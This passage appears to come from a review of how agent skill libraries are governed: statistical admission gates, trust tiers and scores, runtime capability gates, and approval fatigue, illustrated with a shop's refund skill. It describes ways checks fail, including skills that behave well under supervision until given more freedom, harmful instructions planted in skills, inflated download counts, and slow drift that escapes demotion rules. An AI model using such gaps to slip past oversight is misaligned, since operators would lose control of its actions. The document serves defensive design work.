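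All of this requires the registry to recognise that two submissions are versions of the same skill, which depends more on policy and identity checks than on statistics. Once a version is in the library, the gate tests later versions against it instead of against no skill. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) shows that if the gate also checks separate kinds of task and tolerates small losses on each, those losses can add up when every edit only has to match the current version. In the paper's experiments with prompts, 13 of 30 runs without a check on each kind of task badly damaged one kind at some point while the average rose. None of the 30 did so when every version had to stay close to the starting level or the best level so far. For the shop, this could mean checking gift-card refunds against the first admitted refund skill, even after several revisions.

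### What existing benchmarks can certify

Chettupalli and Dingari applied these rules to the released results of two benchmarks. Han and colleagues' results covered 392 combinations of skill and configuration, with ten paired results for each. Under the original rule, 5 of these combinations counted as helpful. The betting test admitted none, and the highest wealth was 7.6. Pooling all 40 results for each skill produced one admission.

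The five original positives reflected some real benefit, since skills that looked helpful in one configuration had an average lift of 7.9 points in the other three. But ten results are too few to distinguish a moderate benefit from luck unless the skill wins nearly every time.

The data from Li and colleagues contain larger effects and include 18 paired results for each task's curated skills, one per configuration. A conventional analysis of the finished benchmark, corrected for the number of tests, certified the skills for 21 of the 87 tasks. When Chettupalli and Dingari made the same selection from half of the configurations, 99% of the selected skills also helped in the other half, by 57 points on average, so the benefit is real. But a betting test with a 5% limit per exam certified the skills for only 17 tasks, and with library-wide control and skills arriving one at a time, the average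 fell to 2.4.

To estimate how much evidence would be enough, they resampled each skill's 18 results, treating each draw as a new task variant. The median helpful skill needed 56 variants when each exam had its own 5% limit, and 135 when a limit was divided among all 87 skills. Under that stricter limit, about a fifth of the helpful skills did not pass within 600 variants. Each variant takes six agent runs, three with the skill and three without, so 135 variants require 810 runs per skill.

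Both figures are rough, with 95% intervals of 31 to 75 and 62 to 178. The intervals leave out a larger uncertainty, because the data come from 18 configurations attempting the same task rather than from 18 different tasks, and a skill's effect might vary more from task to task than from model to model. The estimate also covers only skills with a positive result in the same data, which makes them look more helpful than they are. When Chettupalli and Dingari selected skills using half of the configurations and estimated the number of variants needed from the other half, the median under the stricter limit rose from 75 to 109. The gate that replayed 14 held-out tasks therefore used a small fraction of the evidence that a typical helpful skill would need, and most skills are less helpful than those in SkillsBench.

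### Whether stricter rules improve the agent

A lower rate of false admissions matters only if false admissions are harmful, and the experiments give conflicting results on how harmful they are. All of the experiments tested agents that edit a single prompt or skill document, so they are indirect evidence about skill libraries.

Shawn tested small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own prompts. He hid one large, real improvement among many useless edits. Keeping every edit that raised the score meant accepting three or more per run, and 30% to 42% of those were false improvements. The betting test kept only the real improvement. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well, so this experiment supports careful testing more than betting. On the larger of the two models, the careful rules mainly made the outcome more reliable, and the difference in average accuracy was within the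 noise with five runs per rule.

In SAGE, Wang and colleagues compared their paired test with the simple rule on five benchmarks and four models. With the paired test, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of 20 settings, and the final score was higher in all 20. These gains are not due to the significance test alone, because they also weight broken tasks more heavily than fixed ones and cap the share of solved tasks an edit may break. The test limits errors for each edit separately, but not across a long series of edits.

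Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found no such benefit. They preregistered a comparison of two stricter rules with the simple one over whole runs in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and neither stricter rule produced better final accuracy. The decline that Shawn observed under the simple rule appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the preregistered ones. One possible reason is that a prompt admitted by luck keeps its inflated score when the system reuses the same tasks. Later edits must beat that score, which makes the simple rule stricter in practice.

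The reported progress, however, was consistently overstated. After a run with 16 reused test items, the final score on those items exceeded accuracy on new ones by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also point out that picking the best of several candidates before testing it, or reusing the test items for the next decision, voids the guarantee of a test such as Shawn's. An operator who wants to know whether a library has improved therefore needs tasks that were not used to select the skills.

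Wrongly admitting a skill to a library may do more harm than wrongly accepting an edit to a single prompt, though none of these experiments tested this. The next edit can replace a bad prompt, but a useless skill stays in the library, competes with other skills for selection and can influence skills later derived from it.

### When there is no task generator

The method's main assumption is that a program can generate and automatically grade as many fresh tasks as an exam requires. It also assumes that one variant does not affect the next. The 5% limit no longer holds if the agent remembers earlier variants, the provider changes the model for only one side of the comparison, or the examiner discards failed runs selectively. In simulation, a useless skill passed 2.9% of exams with the design intact, 15.5% when a model change affected only the runs with the skill, and 9.9% when the examiner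 dropped a fifth of the skill's losses as technical failures.

Generators exist for some kinds of work. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes a system that generates desktop tasks, the files they need, and a check of the final state. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes one that does the same for copies of websites. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote generators for most of their live trials with planted skills.

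Turning existing tasks into a generator is harder. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a language model looked for ways to vary 332 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. It could change the starting conditions of every task, but it could change the details of the task itself in only 93. For 161 of the others, the checker compares the result with a reference file that the researchers could not regenerate.

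Generated test tasks work fairly well for refunds, because the correct amount follows from the order and the policy. They don't suit apologies to angry customers, because no program can tell whether the wording is right, and a model used as a judge would add its own errors. Even with a good generator, passing shows only that a skill works on the tasks the generator produces. If every generated order were recent, a refund skill with no date limit could still pass.

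Without a generator, an operator can reuse one large set of real tasks under strict conditions. Hamm and Zhang prove that a single set can serve many decisions if whoever proposes the changes learns only whether each one passed, not the tasks, answers or scores. Each verdict still reveals a little about the set, so the operator has to replace it after a certain number of acceptances. The general bound in *TAME* requires about 740 tasks to measure an average gain to within 10 points with 95% confidence for a single decision, and reuse raises that number. The bound is cautious because it doesn't use the many ties that paired tests usually produce, but a shop with a few hundred past tickets about damaged goods still has too few to meet it.

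## Trust tiers and what each one allows

An operator who can only admit or reject a skill has no good option when evidence is scarce. The online shop has only 20 test tickets for its refund skill, far fewer than a strict gate requires. Waiting for more may leave the shop without a useful skill for months, but admitting the skill now means the agent can pay refunds by following three lines of barely tested prose. With a trust tier, the agent can use the skill while an employee approves each payment. If the skill turns out to be bad, the shop mostly loses the employee's time, and every refund the employee approves or refuses is new evidence about the skill.

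*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that if an operator cannot tell checked skills from unchecked ones, a person has to approve every irreversible action, such as a payment or an email. People who face that many requests start approving them without reading. If some skills can act without approval, reviewers see fewer requests and have time to consider each one.

Tiers limit actions, so they offer little protection against bad advice. For example, a skill that states the wrong claim period can mislead the agent on any tier where the agent reads it, even if the agent only writes to a customer.

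### From metadata to autonomous execution

Jiang and colleagues propose four tiers. At Tier 1 (metadata only), the agent sees the skill's name and description. At Tier 2 (instruction access), it also loads the instructions. At Tier 3 (supervised execution), the skill can trigger actions, but "each action requires user approval or runs within a constrained sandbox". At Tier 4 (autonomous execution), nobody approves individual actions, but monitoring and preset permissions still apply.

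A skill on Tier 3 runs either with an employee's approval or in a sandbox. The refund skill needs the approval to make real refunds, because a sandbox with a mock payment system would not send the customer the €40. A sandbox suits a script that reformats files, which can run there without anyone having to check it.

Tier 2 is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because an agent that already has a payment tool can read "refund the full price" in a skill and issue the refund. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Tier 2 isolates a skill only if the runtime, the program that executes the agent's actions, blocks tools while the agent reads and requires separate approval to use them. Otherwise, Tier 2 effectively becomes Tier 3.

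Untrusted skills start on Tier 1, and moving up requires an explicit decision backed by a check of the skill's origin. A skill that has behaved reliably on Tier 3 over several uses may move to Tier 4. A single safety violation should trigger demotion. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many uses are enough, what counts as a violation or how many tiers the skill drops. The demotion rule is also sensitive to false alarms. If a monitor wrongly reports a violation once in a thousand uses, a faultless skill has a 63% chance of being demoted within its first thousand uses.

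The runtime has to control these moves, because a skill's description could persuade the agent to load it on a higher tier. Jiang and colleagues also want any skill that cleans up after a failure to have at least as much trust as the skill that failed. A skill that reverses wrong refunds would therefore need to be on the same tier as the refund skill or a higher one.

### A trust score with four levels

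Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, considers a split into safe and unsafe skills too coarse, since skills range from anonymous uploads to signed packages with years of use behind them. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, gives each skill four marks between 0 and 1 and combines them:

T = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history.

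Provenance measures how well the author is identified and whether the skill is signed. Behaviour is the result of a static analysis, which examines the skill without running it. Community covers use, age and reviews, and history covers past security problems. If the skill depends on others, the tool multiplies T by the lowest score among them. The result then shrinks with the number of days d since the last update:

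score = T × (lowest score among dependencies) × e^(−0.01d).

At this rate, the score halves about every 69 days. A score below 0.25 means level L0 (unsigned). Level L1 (signed) starts at 0.25, L2 (community verified) at 0.50, and L3 (formally verified) at 0.75.

The level names can mislead. Suppose the shop signs its new refund skill and gets full marks for provenance. The analysis finds nothing wrong with the three lines of prose, nobody has used the skill yet, and its history is clean. The score is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the skill counts as formally verified before its first use and without a date check. If nobody signs it, it scores 0.5 and counts as community verified, although it has no users. If the tool gave a new skill no credit for its empty history, the unsigned version would score 0.3 and count as signed.

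A weighted sum also lets high scores on some factors offset a low score on another. A popular, signed skill with a clean history scores 0.7, which places it in L2, even if the analysis finds a critical violation and gives it 0 for behaviour.

Dependencies lower the score quickly. If the refund skill calls a currency skill that scores 0.6, its own score falls from 0.8 to 0.48, which puts it at L1. This rule covers only declared dependencies, so the score of an undeclared descendant, such as the exchange skill, would not fall.

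The decay is fast too. Without an update, the refund skill would leave L3 within a week and L2 after 47 days, and even a skill with a perfect score would leave L3 after 29 days. An update resets the clock and triggers a recalculation of all four marks, so a trivial edit can restore the score, while a skill that works well every day and needs no changes keeps losing trust.

A company can use the levels to decide which skills to install, for example by requiring at least L2 in production. Once installed, an L2 skill faces no payment limit that an L3 skill doesn't also face. Bhardwaj proves that better marks never lower a skill's score. This encourages skill authors to improve their work, but it doesn't show that the score reflects risk.

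### A level that only a person may raise

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a design for companies that run agents every day. Each skill has one of four levels, stored in the header of its file:

- At *shadow*, the agent drafts an action but never carries it out.
- At *assist*, a person approves each draft before the agent acts.
- At *autonomous-sampled*, the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample.
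- At *full*, the agent acts freely and people audit the results afterwards.

Only a person may raise a skill's trust level. A deterministic controller (a program with fixed rules and no language model) may lower it after a severe regression and logs the change. Agents cannot edit the level. Some actions always need approval, including legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold.

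At the shadow tier, the refund skill would prepare refunds while employees continued to handle them. The first request to refund a two-year-old order could expose the missing date check before any money was lost, because the skill's draft would differ from the employee's decision. At assist, an employee would approve each payment. At autonomous-sampled, the agent would pay and an employee might check one refund in ten, which finds rare errors slowly. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the agent would make about 1,000 refunds on average before the employee found an error, and about ten of those would be wrong. At full, the shop would review refunds afterwards, but a €4,000 refund would presumably still need approval.

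Agents may revise a skill's instructions from experience, but Larsen and Moghaddam give no rule that returns a rewritten skill to the shadow level. A refund skill could reach the full level, lose its date check in a revision and still keep that level. Metere, by contrast, treats an edited skill as a new one that needs verification before the next session.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Level | What the skill may do | Who approves | What raises a skill to this level |
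|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-tier model | Tier 1, metadata only | Appear by name and description | Nobody | Starting point for untrusted skills |
| | Tier 2, instruction access | Guide the agent's reasoning | A separate check controls tool use | A decision backed by a check of origin |
| | Tier 3, supervised execution | Cause actions | The user, for each action, unless it runs in a sandbox | A decision backed by a check of origin |
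| | Tier 4, autonomous execution | Cause actions within preset permissions | Nobody for individual actions | Reliable behaviour on Tier 3 over several uses |
| Trust score | L0 to L3 | Be installed, if it meets the operator's minimum level | Nobody for individual actions | A score of 0.25 for L1, 0.50 for L2 and 0.75 for L3 |
| Per-skill gradient | Shadow | Produce drafts | Nobody, since nothing happens | Starting point |
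| | Assist | Cause actions after approval | A person, for each draft | A person's decision, with no fixed criteria |
| | Autonomous-sampled | Cause actions | A person checks a sample afterwards | A person's decision, with no fixed criteria |
| | Full | Cause actions, except sensitive ones | Nobody in advance, with a later audit | A person's decision, with no fixed criteria |

None of these papers compares an agent that uses trust tiers with one that doesn't. The four-tier model is a proposal in a survey. Of the 19 systems that Jiang and colleagues classify, eight have no governance, and only Claude Code is listed as using trust tiers. Larsen and Moghaddam describe their paper as a position paper and leave open how results should move a skill between tiers.

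Bhardwaj tested the score only on ten simulated skill histories. The score never fell when the evidence improved, which the formula guarantees. When Bhardwaj replaced the default weights with 100 random sets, a skill's score typically varied by 13% around its average. Bhardwaj says skills with mixed marks varied by 25% or more, although the published range ends at 17%. For such skills, the choice of weights can determine the level. Tencent's Cold, Warm and Hot tiers were tested with real agents, but they determine only whether the agent sees a skill.

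### Scores or fixed levels

Metere rejects continuous scores because an agent could repeatedly argue its way to slightly more permission. With a fixed set of levels (Metere's are unverified, declared, tested and formal), someone has to make a definite decision, which others can audit and revoke in one step. The objection is weaker against Bhardwaj's score, which a program computes from signatures, scans and records. But outsiders can influence some of those records. Jiang and colleagues report that 4,000 fake downloads had boosted the ranking of ClawHub's most downloaded skill.

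*After the Party* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw registry, criticizes the information lost when different findings about a skill are combined into a single score. Complete metadata doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the skill, and a match with a scanner's rule doesn't show what the skill does when it runs. An operator who sees only 0.7 can't tell whether the skill is well made by an unknown author or dangerous and popular.

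The main advantage of scores is precision. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a system in which each capability has its own threshold. Looking up an order might require a score of 0.3, sending an email 0.5 and making a payment 0.9. A capability can also require a minimum score on particular kinds of evidence, so popularity could not make up for a failed scan. The system recalculates permissions at every step and withdraws them as soon as trust falls too low. A single level for the whole skill does not allow these distinctions, so Larsen and Moghaddam need a separate rule for large refunds.

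Bhardwaj's score also ends in four levels, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the level should be set by a formula or by a decision someone is accountable for. A reasonable compromise for the shop would be to keep the marks separate, use a score to decide which skills to review first, and have an employee decide which skills may make payments.

### Trust in the skill or in the whole agent

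Larsen and Moghaddam assign trust to individual skills because an agent may be good at one job and unproven at another. In their example, a sales agent assesses potential customers with full autonomy but only drafts contract terms. The shop's agent could likewise answer delivery questions alone while an employee approves its refunds.

However, a skill's effects also depend on the model, the other skills in its context and the customer's message, and a problem with any of these can affect every skill at once. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* and *AGENTCAP* (2026) therefore calculate trust for each agent. In *AGENTCAP*, an agent starts with a score of 0.8. Each anomaly, such as a blocked request, multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap to 1. After a single anomaly, the agent needs 79 normal results to get back to 0.8. After two anomalies in a row, it can no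 longer write data, and after three, the system confines it to a sandbox. In tests of 23 settings, the system confined the agent after one to ten anomalies, and the one legitimate request in each trial still went through.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tested another rule for whole agents on 100 simulated runs. The rule combines estimates of trust, stability and risk into a readiness score, which corresponds to one of six levels of authority. The agent rises one level after three good readings in a row, and falls only if readiness drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. After a sudden decline, the rule cut authority immediately, while a version that required three readings in both directions took two steps longer. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, few single drops were large enough to trigger the rule. The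 agent had more authority than its readiness justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 for the slower version. A refund skill that gradually becomes outdated could escape such a rule in the same way.

Agent-level trust also restricts unrelated work. Under *AGENTCAP*'s default settings, two consecutive anomalies in refunds would stop the shop's agent from updating delivery addresses too. An operator can combine skill-level and agent-level trust by allowing an action only if the skill's level and the agent's current condition both permit it. Since a skill that helps one model can hurt another, it would also make sense to record which model was using the skill when it earned its level.

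### Automatic or human promotion

The case for promoting skills based on results is that it scales. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) ties a skill's autonomy to its record of successful runs and to how much of its work automatic checks cover. It compares this to how companies give engineers more independence as they prove themselves. A skill without such checks stays under full human oversight, so an operator with hundreds of skills can reduce supervision by writing more checks.

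Larsen and Moghaddam require a person so that somebody is accountable for each increase in autonomy. They also warn that fast feedback loops can react to noise. Metere's runtime never raises a trust level during a session, but an automated test suite may raise one before the session starts. So Metere mainly wants to stop a running agent from gaining trust.

Having a person approve each promotion takes little time compared with having them approve each action. A skill needs only three promotion decisions to move from shadow to full, while the assist tier requires an approval for every refund. The greater risk is that the person relies on poor evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires both good results and human authorization for promotion. It points out that a low rate of corrections may mean that the skill is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking, and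 recommends occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer notices. The paper's pilot measured the quality of the agent's output and did not test this promotion rule.

*Skill-as-API* (2026) goes further and argues that success should not earn lasting access. Its tiers apply to outside agents that call a company's skills. A caller drops one tier after three failures in a row. It also drops one tier after successfully completing a joint project, although completing a project cannot take it below the second-lowest tier. Good work counts only as evidence for a later request. This makes sense for a supplier's agent that needs the shop's refund skill for one project, but the shop's own agent handles refunds every day and would need repeated approvals for the same work.

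### Origin or behaviour as evidence

An operator can check a skill's origin before the agent uses it. *Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) describes a working registry with two tiers, "verified" for Anthropic's official skills and "community" for everything else. A skill's results never move it between tiers, because Saha and Hemanth expect ratings and promotion ladders to inflate until they mean little. They cite earlier work for this but don't test it on their own registry. The tier is only advice to the user and never blocks an installation. A nightly job copies updates from Anthropic's official skills into the registry, so a verified skill can change without a new review by the registry's maintainers.

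Xu and Yan (2026), in *Agent Skills for Large Language Models*, base a skill's tier on its origin and test results. An unvetted skill gets no tools, and one reviewed by the community gets read-only tools. A skill vetted by the user's own organization may use the tools it declares, but not the network. Only a vendor-certified skill gets full access, after a scan, a semantic check, a sandbox run and a comparison of its declared and observed permissions. A skill can be promoted after clean use or demoted after unexpected tool calls. Xu and Yan describe this as a proposal that nobody has yet validated. It would suit the shop badly, because the shop's own refund skill would reach the third tier at most and could not contact an outside payment company.

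Metere objects that a signature is no evidence of how a skill behaves. For instance, the refund skill in the earlier example was signed but had no date check.

Evidence from use addresses this directly, but it accumulates slowly and covers only the cases that come up. After 20 refunds without an error, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 error-free refunds, and even those show little about gift cards if every customer paid by credit or debit card. Good behaviour under supervision is also weak evidence against malice, since an author can design a skill to do no harm until it has more freedom. Origin is therefore most useful for choosing an unknown skill's starting tier, and behaviour for deciding whether to change that tier later.

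## Enforcing a skill's limits while it runs

A trust tier has an effect only if a program blocks the actions it forbids. In Metere's design, this program is a capability gate, a runtime layer between the agent and its tools. When the agent asks to pay a refund, for example, the gate checks what the current skill is allowed to do, then makes the payment, refuses it or asks a person.

### The manifest and the checks at startup

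Metere writes a skill as Skill = (M, content, σ). The content is the SKILL.md file with any scripts. The signature σ is a code made with the signer's private key, and it stops matching if anyone changes the skill. M is the manifest, a machine-readable statement with five fields: a confidentiality label, the capabilities the skill is meant to use, the signer, a version number and a verification level. Capabilities come from a short fixed vocabulary that covers, for example, reading files in a folder, deleting files, contacting a website and posting to a channel. Payments use pay(token, amount), where the token is a currency. The refund skill would have to declare this capability, along with those for looking up the order, sending the confirmation email and closing the ticket.

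When the runtime starts, and before it reads any outside input, it goes through seven steps for each skill:

1. It reads the manifest and rejects missing or unknown fields.
2. It looks up the signer in the operator's list of trusted signers.
3. It checks the signature against the manifest and the content.
4. It checks that the signer may sign skills this confidential.
5. It checks that the operator may load skills this confidential.
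6. It checks that the signer has the authority to grant the stated verification level.
7. It registers the declared capabilities and the level with the gate.

If a check fails, the skill doesn't load and the runtime records the failure. After loading, the set of skills stays fixed for the session, so a refund skill that the agent writes during it can't load until the next one starts. Editing a loaded skill counts as an irreversible action, so the agent's edit goes to the gate for approval. The log keeps fingerprints of both versions.

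Claude Code is less strict. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, it watches the skill folders and picks up changes during the session. A permission could therefore stay in force after the text it was granted for has changed. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes checking at each action that the skill and all its dependencies are still the approved versions.

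### Reversible and irreversible actions

The gate treats an action as reversible if the runtime can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. These actions go through a transaction buffer, which holds the change in memory, then commits it or rolls it back. Closing the lamp customer's ticket can work this way if the ticket system supports rollback.

A payment is irreversible in Metere's sense because the runtime cannot undo it alone, even though the shop might persuade the customer or the bank to return the €40. The email is irreversible too. The runtime classifies an action only by the route it takes, so a file change is reversible only if it passes through the buffer.

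Each irreversible action takes four steps:

- **Request.** The agent submits the operation, its details and its reasons, and the runtime logs them.
- **Decide.** A broker approves or denies the request. The broker can be a person, a file of rules that the agent cannot reach, a remote service, or a default that denies everything.
- **Execute.** If the broker approved, the runtime performs the action and logs either success or an error.
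- **Audit.** A shared number links the records, so that a reviewer can follow the action from request to result.

If the broker is a person who doesn't answer in time, the request is denied by default. If the broker is a file of rules, the shop could use it to approve refunds up to €100 automatically. The shop could not easily add the 30-day limit, because the rules can only check the capability and the details in the call, and a payment call may well omit the delivery date.

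### The refund payment at each level

The verification level determines when the broker decides for itself and when it follows the manifest. The table covers the case where an employee acts as the broker.

| Level | Basis for the level | Payment listed in the manifest | Payment missing from the manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None, the default | The employee decides | The employee decides |
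| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Approved automatically and logged | The employee decides |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | As for declared, with a check between rounds that can end the session | As for declared |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its list | As for tested | As for tested |

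At the *unverified* level, the employee gets two approval requests for each lamp refund, one for the €40 and one for the email, or 200 a day at 100 refunds. Once one person has read the skill and signed off on it, it moves up to *declared* and the requests stop, even though that person could overlook the missing date check. Moving up to *tested* or *formal* doesn't change who approves the payment.

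The last column leaves out a contradiction in Metere's rules. In describing the vocabulary, Metere says the gate denies any capability missing from the manifest, but the rules for the levels send the same request to the broker, who may approve it. The stricter reading is closer to the sandbox Bhardwaj describes, in which a skill can't reach any resource outside its declared set. For payments the stricter reading seems safer, although a task would fail whenever the manifest omitted a capability it needed.

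### Matching effects to approved actions

Metere also gives a criterion for whether the gate has worked. Let D be the changes observed in a chosen set of objects, such as files or accounts, between the start and the end of a run. Let S be the log records of irreversible actions that the runtime approved and successfully executed. The run passes if

{(operation, target) for each change in D} = {(operation, target) for each record in S},

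counting repeats. Every change needs its own record, and every record its own change.

If the log shows one refund to the lamp customer and the payment system shows two, the run fails. It also fails if the log records a successful payment that never arrived, or if the shop approved a payment to one customer and the money went to another. The criterion thus detects forged records, silent failures, wrong targets and actions that bypass the gate.

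It compares operations and targets but not contents. A €400 refund to the right customer would pass even if the employee had approved only €40, and so would a correctly logged refund for a two-year-old lamp. Metere also lists as gaps that an agent can leak private data without changing anything, and that outsiders can change the same objects during the run. In a busy shop, an employee who pays a refund by hand could look like an agent bypassing the gate.

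Another problem with the formula is that S contains only irreversible actions, while D also includes committed reversible changes, such as a closed ticket. Read literally, the check would fail on an ordinary refund that also closes a ticket, unless the shop left tickets out of the comparison. The check also runs too late to stop the refund, because it can end the session between rounds only after the money has been sent.

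The same criterion decides whether a skill may rise to *tested*. The operator runs the skill alongside agents told to delete and alter things, and the skill passes if the log matches the changes in every round. This mostly tests the runtime, so the three-line refund skill would pass as long as the gate recorded its payments accurately, even if they all broke the returns policy.

### What the tests showed

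Metere describes the evaluation as a sketch in the introduction, but the paper also reports results. In 27,000 runs with 10 to 200 files, the test program either left the run alone or planted one of the four detectable faults. The check found every fault and raised no false alarms. This was almost certain, because each planted fault makes the two sides of the equation differ. The tests confirm that the check works, but they don't measure how often real agents cause such faults.

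A second test used 9,724 requests, about half of them meant to be harmful, written by models from ten families. The open-source version of Metere's system stopped 76.3% of the harmful requests and no legitimate ones. A fuller version stopped 80.2% of the harmful requests and 0.6% of the legitimate ones. Metere, whose company makes the system, says that in most of the missed requests the model had failed to produce anything harmful, and that the system caught every request with a real fault. Both versions also scan for leaked data, so the figures don't measure the effect of the criterion alone. Neither test measured how many approvals each level saves or whether skills at higher levels do less damage, which is the main argument for having levels.

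The simpler idea of enforcing a manifest at every tool call has better evidence. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) wrote a manifest for each of 50 skills from its safe version, then ran versions with a harmful instruction added. With three coding agents, enforcement cut the share of runs in which the harm occurred from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instruction blended in, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when it was obvious. The system approved every permission a manifest declared, so an attentive user might have stopped more.

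Enforcing the limits also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed, from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole loss came from the Codex agent, whose completion rate fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. Pan and colleagues suggest that the manifests omitted permissions Codex needed. Average token use rose by about a quarter. The remaining harm often required no extra permission, because a skill that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email.

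### Inherited permissions

Most skills have no such manifest and normally act with whatever access the agent's session already has, including its files, accounts and passwords. The Agent Skills format has an `allowed-tools` field, but it does the opposite of Metere's list. In Claude Code, it removes the approval request for the tools it names and leaves all the others available. If the refund skill named the payment tool there, the shop would lose its approval step for payments without gaining any protection.

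In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half showed signs that they could run shell commands, which can do nearly anything the user can. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools. Among those, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't need, and some did both. The header field for listing tools also has no way to express access to passwords. These figures depend on a language model's reading of each skill, using a scanner run by the researchers' own company, and repeat scans agreed on whether a skill was malicious only 84% of the time. Even so, an operator can hardly rely on these declarations to decide what a skill may do while it runs.

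Shell commands are also hard for a gate to check because a single command can start a script that reads files, installs software and contacts a server. SkillGuard has a second model read the command and its scripts to work out which permissions they need, and blocks the command if that analysis fails.

For the shop, it may be easier to limit the tool than the skill. A payment tool can block refunds above €100, refunds on orders more than 30 days old, and refunds on orders already refunded, whichever skill the agent is following. Someone still has to know the rules and keep them up to date.

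### Influence that outlasts the skill

Metere's gate applies a skill's level while that skill is the "active context", but Metere doesn't define when that period ends. The skill's text may keep influencing the agent after the gate stops applying the level. According to Anthropic, a skill's instructions in Claude Code stay in context across turns, while the permissions from `allowed-tools` end with the user's next message.

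Suppose the agent has refunded the lamp and moves on, in the same session, to a customer who bought three lamps and received one broken. The agent doesn't open the refund skill again, but the line "Refund the full price" is still in its context, so it refunds all three. The payment looks like the agent's own decision, so a gate that chooses limits based on the active skill may apply the wrong ones.

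A model's trace doesn't reliably show whether a skill influenced its decision. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve logic problems with and without a skill, and counted the skill as influential when removing it changed the answer. This happened in 34% of 3,600 runs. They then tried to identify those runs using the model's own statement, mentions of the skill, text similarity, and a model judge's opinion. Of the runs each method picked out, only 31% to 37% were influential, about the same as picking at random. The models said they had used the skill in 95% of runs. The study tested answers, not tool calls, and a payment that follows a skill's unusual steps might be easier to trace. But a gate that depends on knowing which skill caused an action requires information that no one can yet reliably get from a trace.

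A cautious runtime could avoid the question by applying the lowest level of any skill still in context. One unverified skill for wording apologies would then make every payment require approval again until the session ended. *SkillScope* (2026) proposes testing instead whether the user's current task permits and requires the action. The refund for three lamps should fail that test because the customer complained about only one. But the agent can apply the test correctly only if it understands what the customer wants, and it has just misunderstood that.

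### Approval fatigue

All of these designs send some decisions to a person, so they are vulnerable to approval fatigue, the habit of approving frequent requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone does little to prove fatigue. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

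The testers were working in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The study also supports a product decision by the company that ran it. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, as is other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak review by users contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

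Better approval requests may help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. The gap suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't measure safety, since people also reject plans because they want something else done. The shop could show an employee ten refunds at once, each with its amount, delivery date and earlier refunds. A request that showed only "pay €40" would leave out facts the employee needs to make the decision.

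The other remedy is to let a program decide which actions need a person's approval. In May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) described screening actions by risk as the only approach that promised both few approval requests and high security, and noted that no product used it. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most paid plans since August, comes close to this approach. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. An 11% miss rate is still high for payments, and Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

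### Limits learned with the skill

The designs described so far need somebody to write down the limits. In *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), agents that operate websites and desktop programs learn the limits together with the skill. Each general skill has three kinds of limit: success patterns, which pair a course of action with a sign that it is complete; lessons from failed attempts; and risk guards, which are conditions that must hold before the agent uses the skill. The guards come from moments when the agent noticed a possible breach of a written policy.

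During a task, the model that plans the next step receives the guards and compares them with what is on the screen. If a condition doesn't hold, the model ignores the stored steps and works out the next step from scratch. For the refund skill, a guard might read "check that the order arrived within 30 days". The agent would learn this guard only if the shop had supplied its returns policy and the agent had come across an order that broke that policy, so the single lamp case would not have been enough.

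Reviewers checked the learned skills against a benchmark's safety policies and found that 1 of 46 broke them. Two other learning methods produced 17 unsafe skills out of 39 and 12 out of 16. The paper's summary gives this as a 57.1% reduction, but that is the difference in percentage points between this method's rate, 2.2%, and the average of the other two, 59.3%. The relative reduction is about 96%.

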